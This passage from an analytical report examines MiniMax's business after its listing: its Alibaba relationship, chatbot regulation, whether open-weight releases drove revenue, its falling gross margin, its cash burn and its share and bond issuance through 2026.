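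In July 2026, MiniMax cited its litigation with Hollywood studios as the reason for excluding the United States from H3's licence. The law on secondary infringement has since become more favourable to defendants, though how much more is disputed. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists a Supreme Court decision that limited the contributory liability of internet service providers. Midjourney, an image-generation company that the studios are also suing, has cited that decision to try to narrow their case. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' argument that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. A win for Midjourney on this point would help MiniMax against the secondary claims but not the direct ones.

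New American laws on chatbots pose a risk to Talkie. California, New York, Maine and Utah have passed laws that require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine or to guard against harmful content, particularly about self-harm. California's law, in force from January 2026, adds protections for minors and lets individuals sue for damages. MiniMax said, on legal advice, that Talkie already complied in all material respects in the other three states, and that it would finish the changes for California by the end of 2025 at a reasonable cost.

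Talkie also depends on app stores. In December 2024 Apple removed a version of it in some countries for about two months. MiniMax says Apple gave no reason. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, and MiniMax changed some features before the app returned.

### Alibaba as owner, supplier and customer

Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax before the listing, had appointed one of its directors, and was one of the cornerstone investors. It also sells MiniMax computing power. MiniMax bought $58.3 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025, up from $10.0 million in all of 2024. The 2025 amount was equal to nearly a third of MiniMax's cloud spending on training and inference.

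Alibaba bought $233,009 of API access from MiniMax in those nine months, while MiniMax paid Alibaba about 250 times as much. The two companies have capped their future purchases from each other, as the exchange's rules require. Alibaba may buy up to $650,000 of API access in 2026 and $1.5 million in 2028, while MiniMax may buy up to $115 million of cloud services in 2026 and $135 million in 2028.

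MiniMax says both sides pay standard rates and negotiated the two agreements separately. The arrangement can suit both companies, since MiniMax needs servers and Alibaba recovers part of its investment as cloud revenue. But Alibaba gets paid when MiniMax trains a model, even if the model never makes money. Alibaba's own open-weight models also compete with MiniMax's for developers.

### Why the directors called the business sustainable

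In the listing document, MiniMax's directors say they believe "our business is sustainable", and the listing's sponsors agree. They point out that revenue, paying users and gross margin have grown, while research spending and adjusted losses have fallen as a share of revenue. The adjusted loss fell from over 2,500% of revenue in 2023 to 348.6% in the first nine months of 2025. The directors also expected 2025 revenue to meet the exchange's requirement for a "Commercial Company", a status MiniMax did not yet have.

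MiniMax was losing less for each dollar of sales, even though its total adjusted loss was still rising. The directors are relying on a growing industry, more capable and cheaper models, more ways to charge app users, and a more efficient organisation. They do not mention open releases among these plans. They expect net losses to continue "in the foreseeable future" and give no date for breaking even.

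## Have the open models paid since the listing?

MiniMax's directors had counted on growth, and revenue rose quickly. The company took in $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Open Platform overtook the apps and supplied 63.4% of revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier. But the adjusted net loss also more than doubled, to $293.0 million.

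In this table, the figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year totals minus the first half (rounding means the columns may not add up exactly):

| $ million | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Platform and other enterprise services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 |
| Apps | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| Total revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
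| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.4 | 296.9 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 293.0 |

The Open Platform's revenue roughly doubled in the last quarter of 2025, to about $10.5 million from an average of $5.1 million in the previous three quarters. The fourth-quarter figures here are the annual totals minus the nine-month figures in the listing document. App revenue fell in the same quarter, from about $16.8 million to $15.1 million, so the Open Platform accounted for all of the company's growth. MiniMax's sales growth accelerated again in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was 81.8% higher than in the first. That works out to about $41 million in the first quarter and $75 million in the second.

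### Did open weights cause the growth?

The timing supports the view that the open models have paid, since MiniMax released M2 four weeks into that last quarter of 2025. MiniMax says M2 was the first Chinese model to exceed 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter and topped the trending list on Hugging Face, the site where developers download open models. M2.5 reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings soon after its release in February 2026. That month, average daily use of the M2 series was more than six times its December level.

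The Hugging Face ranking clearly results from openness, because developers can't download a closed model. The OpenRouter rankings are harder to interpret because OpenRouter counts a model's tokens whichever company serves them, and the licences for M2 and M2.5 let other hosts sell both models without paying MiniMax. Some of this traffic may therefore have earned money for other companies, and the interim results don't give MiniMax's own share. M2's early traffic also came while MiniMax was offering its API for free.

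MiniMax also released two closed models in October 2025, Speech 2.6 and the video model Hailuo 2.3. Some of the quarter's new API revenue must have come from them, but MiniMax doesn't report how much.

Low prices are another possible cause. MiniMax advertised that M2.5 could run for an hour at 100 tokens per second for one dollar. (It also said $10,000 would keep four agents running for a year, but at a dollar an hour that pays for little more than one agent.) An open licence helps keep prices low by letting other hosts compete, but a company can also sell a closed model cheaply.

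Demand for agents, which call a model at every step of a long task, was growing too. MiniMax's platform processed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). Any cheap model that was good at coding would have benefited from the growing demand.

MiniMax attributes the Open Platform's growth to more paying customers, more API calls and the rapid adoption of its Token Plan, a subscription. Use of its earlier Coding Plan had already grown more than tenfold between December and February. Subscribers use MiniMax's servers, so they don't need the weights. But subscriptions probably don't account for most of the platform's revenue. Companies usually record subscription income over the period it covers, and MiniMax recorded only $34.1 million of its first-half revenue that way, including any from its apps. If it records Token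 Plan income this way, more than half of the Open Platform's $73.9 million came from other sales.

Foreign sales were the better evidence in 2025 that openness paid, but that evidence has since weakened. Revenue from outside mainland China doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue from mainland China rose 3.6 times.

Growth also accelerated as MiniMax became less open. For most of the first quarter of 2026, its newest model was M2.5, which any host could sell. It launched M2.7 in March without downloadable weights, then released them in the second quarter under a non-commercial licence. That quarter it also sold M3 through its API before releasing the model's weights. The restrictions may have kept customers from moving to cheaper hosts, or they may have made no difference because customers mainly wanted a better model. Under either explanation, open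 weights contributed little to the second quarter's growth.

A more recent model, M3.1 Flash, drew heavy use before anyone could download it. It first appeared anonymously under the name Space Bunny, and MiniMax says this early version processed more than 200 trillion tokens. M2, at 50 billion tokens a day, would take about 11 years to process that many. Anonymous previews are usually free, so the figure is little evidence of what developers would pay, but it does show that they will adopt a model without knowing who made it or having its weights. MiniMax officially launched the model in October 2026 and released the weights four days later, on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

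Yan doesn't claim that openness produced the revenue either. When asked at the August results meeting whether it would hurt sales, he said that a model's long-term pricing power depends on its quality, cost, stability and speed of improvement, not on whether it is open source, according to 虎嗅网's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026). MiniMax argues that openness makes models easier to try and gets them into cloud platforms and developers' tools sooner. The video model H3 had more than 24 million downloads in just over three weeks, and MiniMax says use of its own paid H3 service also grew rapidly.

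Open weights probably helped M2 get noticed in late 2025, when few developers outside China had a reason to try MiniMax's language models. There is much less evidence that open weights caused the larger increase in sales that followed.

### Why did the margin fall?

MiniMax compares its 17.9% gross margin with 12.1% a year earlier and attributes the rise to "improving infrastructure efficiency". It doesn't mention that the margin was 33.7% in the second half of 2025. The margin was already falling before the listing, from about 38% in the third quarter of 2025 to 30% in the fourth.

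The interim results don't give separate gross margins for the apps and the Open Platform. But if the apps didn't make a gross loss, the Open Platform earned at most the full $20.8 million of gross profit, or 28% of its $73.9 million in revenue. Its gross margin had been 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025.

The apps may have lost money, as they probably did in the first half of 2025. The company's gross profit in that period was smaller than the Open Platform alone would have earned at a 69.4% margin, and the shortfall implies that the apps lost about 13 cents per dollar of revenue. If they lost money at the same rate in 2026, the Open Platform's margin was roughly 35%. That margin could have stayed at 69.4% only if the apps lost about $30 million on revenue of $42.6 million, which is hard to believe.

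M3 can't explain much of the fall because it came out only in June, though it is nearly twice the size of M2 and MiniMax charged about the same for it. The cost of owning equipment can't explain much either. MiniMax's property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the half-year, but the company recorded only $2.3 million of depreciation.

A change in what the Open Platform sells is a more likely explanation. In 2025 its revenue was small and included closed speech and video models, reserved server capacity, and licences that cost MiniMax almost nothing to serve. In 2026 it sold far more text for agents, at low prices and partly through subscriptions.

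MiniMax also seems to have earned less per token. In August its sales to businesses were running at about $53 million a month, 15 times the Open Platform's monthly average in the last quarter of 2025. Token use in July was already 20 times January's. Unless January's sales were below that average, revenue per token fell by at least a quarter. List prices barely changed between the M2 series and M3, so the cause was probably subscriptions and the discount for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Agents often qualify for this discount because they constantly reread the same files and instructions.

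Open weights may have added to the pressure, since other hosts could undercut MiniMax on M2.5. But DeepSeek and other rivals also kept prices low, and MiniMax would have faced that competition even if M2.5 had been closed. The available figures don't separate the two effects.

### What would August's sales pay for?

The most impressive figure from the results meeting was annual recurring revenue (ARR) of more than $800 million in August. ARR projects the current rate of sales over a full year. It isn't recorded revenue, as 刘 (2026) points out in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*. MiniMax's second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $300 million, so August sales must have been about 2.7 times the second-quarter monthly average to reach $800 million. This is possible after the releases of M3 and H3, but the accounts for the second half will have to confirm it.

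Business customers accounted for about 80% of the ARR, or $640 million. MiniMax counted more than 2 million companies and developers as customers, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The $640 million averages about $320 a year per customer, so most of them must be small or not paying at all.

If August's rate lasted for six months, MiniMax would take in $400 million. That would yield about $72 million of gross profit at the first-half margin of 17.9%, or $278 million at the Open Platform's old margin of 69.4%. Either amount would be less than the $297 million MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half, even before about $57 million of selling and administrative expenses.

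How much MiniMax has to grow depends heavily on its margin. To cover research spending at the first-half level, it would need about $3.3 billion of revenue a year at a 17.9% margin, four times its August rate. At a 69.4% margin, it would need about $860 million, slightly more than its August rate.

But research spending also grew, by 138.8% over the year. MiniMax points out that revenue grew faster, by 283.1%. Compared with the second half of 2025, however, revenue grew only slightly faster, by 140% against 131% for research spending. Gross profit covered 7.0% of research spending in the first half of 2026, compared with 7.9% in 2025 as a whole and almost 13% in the second half of that year.

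Most of this money goes into text models, the kind that MiniMax gives away. Yan said at the meeting that they are the highest priority for computing power and receive about four times the training resources of video models. The next version, M3 Pro, will cost more, as MiniMax expects it to have about 3 trillion parameters, seven times as many as M3.

### Can cheaper inference restore the margin?

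Yan plans to raise the low margin by making the models cheaper to run. He set a target of cutting M3.1's inference cost to about a third of M3's at launch. MiniMax would pass on part of the saving through lower prices, which should increase use, and keep the rest. He therefore sees no contradiction between cutting prices and raising the margin.

MiniMax had already made some of this saving. Yan said its text models could process about three times as much on the same computing power as two months earlier. M3.1 Flash goes further by applying sparse attention more aggressively, so it uses even less of the earlier text for each token.

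MiniMax passes part of the saving on to customers through M3.1 Flash's prices. It charges $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.015 per million cached input tokens. The input and output prices are at least 50% below M3's, and the cached input price is more than 70% below, according to 财经网's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), a company announcement that the site republished. MiniMax says customers pay 70% less in total for agent tasks than with the previous model.

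Suppose text that used to sell for $1 cost MiniMax 72 cents to serve, in line with the 28% margin, and now costs 24 cents. If the price falls by half, the margin rises to 52%, but the gross profit on the same text falls from 28 cents to 26. If the price falls by 70%, the margin drops to 20% and the gross profit to 6 cents, so MiniMax must sell almost five times as much text to earn what it did before. Agents read mostly cached input, so the price cut for them is probably closer to 70%. MiniMax would do better than this if part of the customers' saving comes from using fewer tokens, which also lowers its costs.

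Yan can therefore be right about the margin and still need enormous growth in use. He also has limited control over prices. DeepSeek updated its low-cost model, V4.1 Flash, two days before M3.1 Flash came out, and MiniMax conceded in its announcement that DeepSeek's model scores higher on software engineering. Business customers can switch as soon as another model is better or cheaper.

MiniMax is also adapting M3 and H3 to run on Chinese chips. Yan said in August that a large cluster of these chips would soon be online and gradually take over some customer traffic. The cluster would give MiniMax another source of computing power, but its effect on costs is still unclear.

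### Who pays in the meantime?

MiniMax relies on investors for cash, and needs them more often than its listing document suggested. It had assumed that it would use $27.9 million a month. In the first half of 2026, it received about $675 million from the listing, including an option to sell extra shares, and $98 million in new bank loans. Its cash and investments rose by only $272 million, to $1,322.8 million, so it used roughly $500 million, or $84 million a month. About half of this went into advance payments, deposits and similar assets. MiniMax also owed suppliers $112 million more in June than in December, because they billed it for more than it paid them.

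At $84 million a month, the June balance would have lasted about 16 months. In July MiniMax raised another $2 billion by selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and issuing HK$6.5 billion of interest-free bonds due in 2027. Bondholders can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$335 each. After the August results the company was worth about HK$110 billion, or roughly HK$315 a share. If the share price is below HK$335 when the bonds fall due, holders will probably want the roughly $830 million repaid in cash.

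MiniMax has more than $3 billion, enough to continue for about three years at its first-half rate, but it plans to spend faster. In its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders dated 26 August, MiniMax says it will put 80% of the July money into AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. That adds about $93 million a month to research-related spending, which averaged $49 million a month in the first half. Some of this will buy equipment that lasts for years, but the total is far more than August's sales could support at any margin MiniMax has reported.

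MiniMax originally expected to spend its listing proceeds by the end of 2030, but it has brought that spending forward. By 21 August 2026 it had spent 74% of the money, including everything it had set aside for model-training infrastructure.

In the circular, MiniMax asked shareholders for permission to issue up to 20% more shares. They had granted the same permission in June, and MiniMax had used or committed 88% of it by mid-July. The company said it had no concrete plan for another sale but wanted to be able to act quickly. If it issued all the shares, the stake of public shareholders other than Alibaba would fall from 62.4% to 52.0%. Yan had to abstain from voting in favour of this proposal at the meeting called for 15 September.

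MiniMax also asked to raise the limits on its dealings with Alibaba, which by then owned 11.36% of the company. The 2026 limit on cloud purchases would rise from $115 million to $300 million, and the 2028 limit from $135 million to $500 million. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $75.6 million on Alibaba's cloud services, almost as much as in all of 2025.

Alibaba could also buy more from MiniMax, up to $7.5 million of API access in 2026 and $33 million in 2028. It bought only about $500,000 in the first half of 2026. According to the circular, the increase should come from speech models in Alibaba's media services, text models in its software and joint products for particular industries. Alibaba has the servers to run MiniMax's open text models itself, but it can get the closed speech models only from MiniMax.
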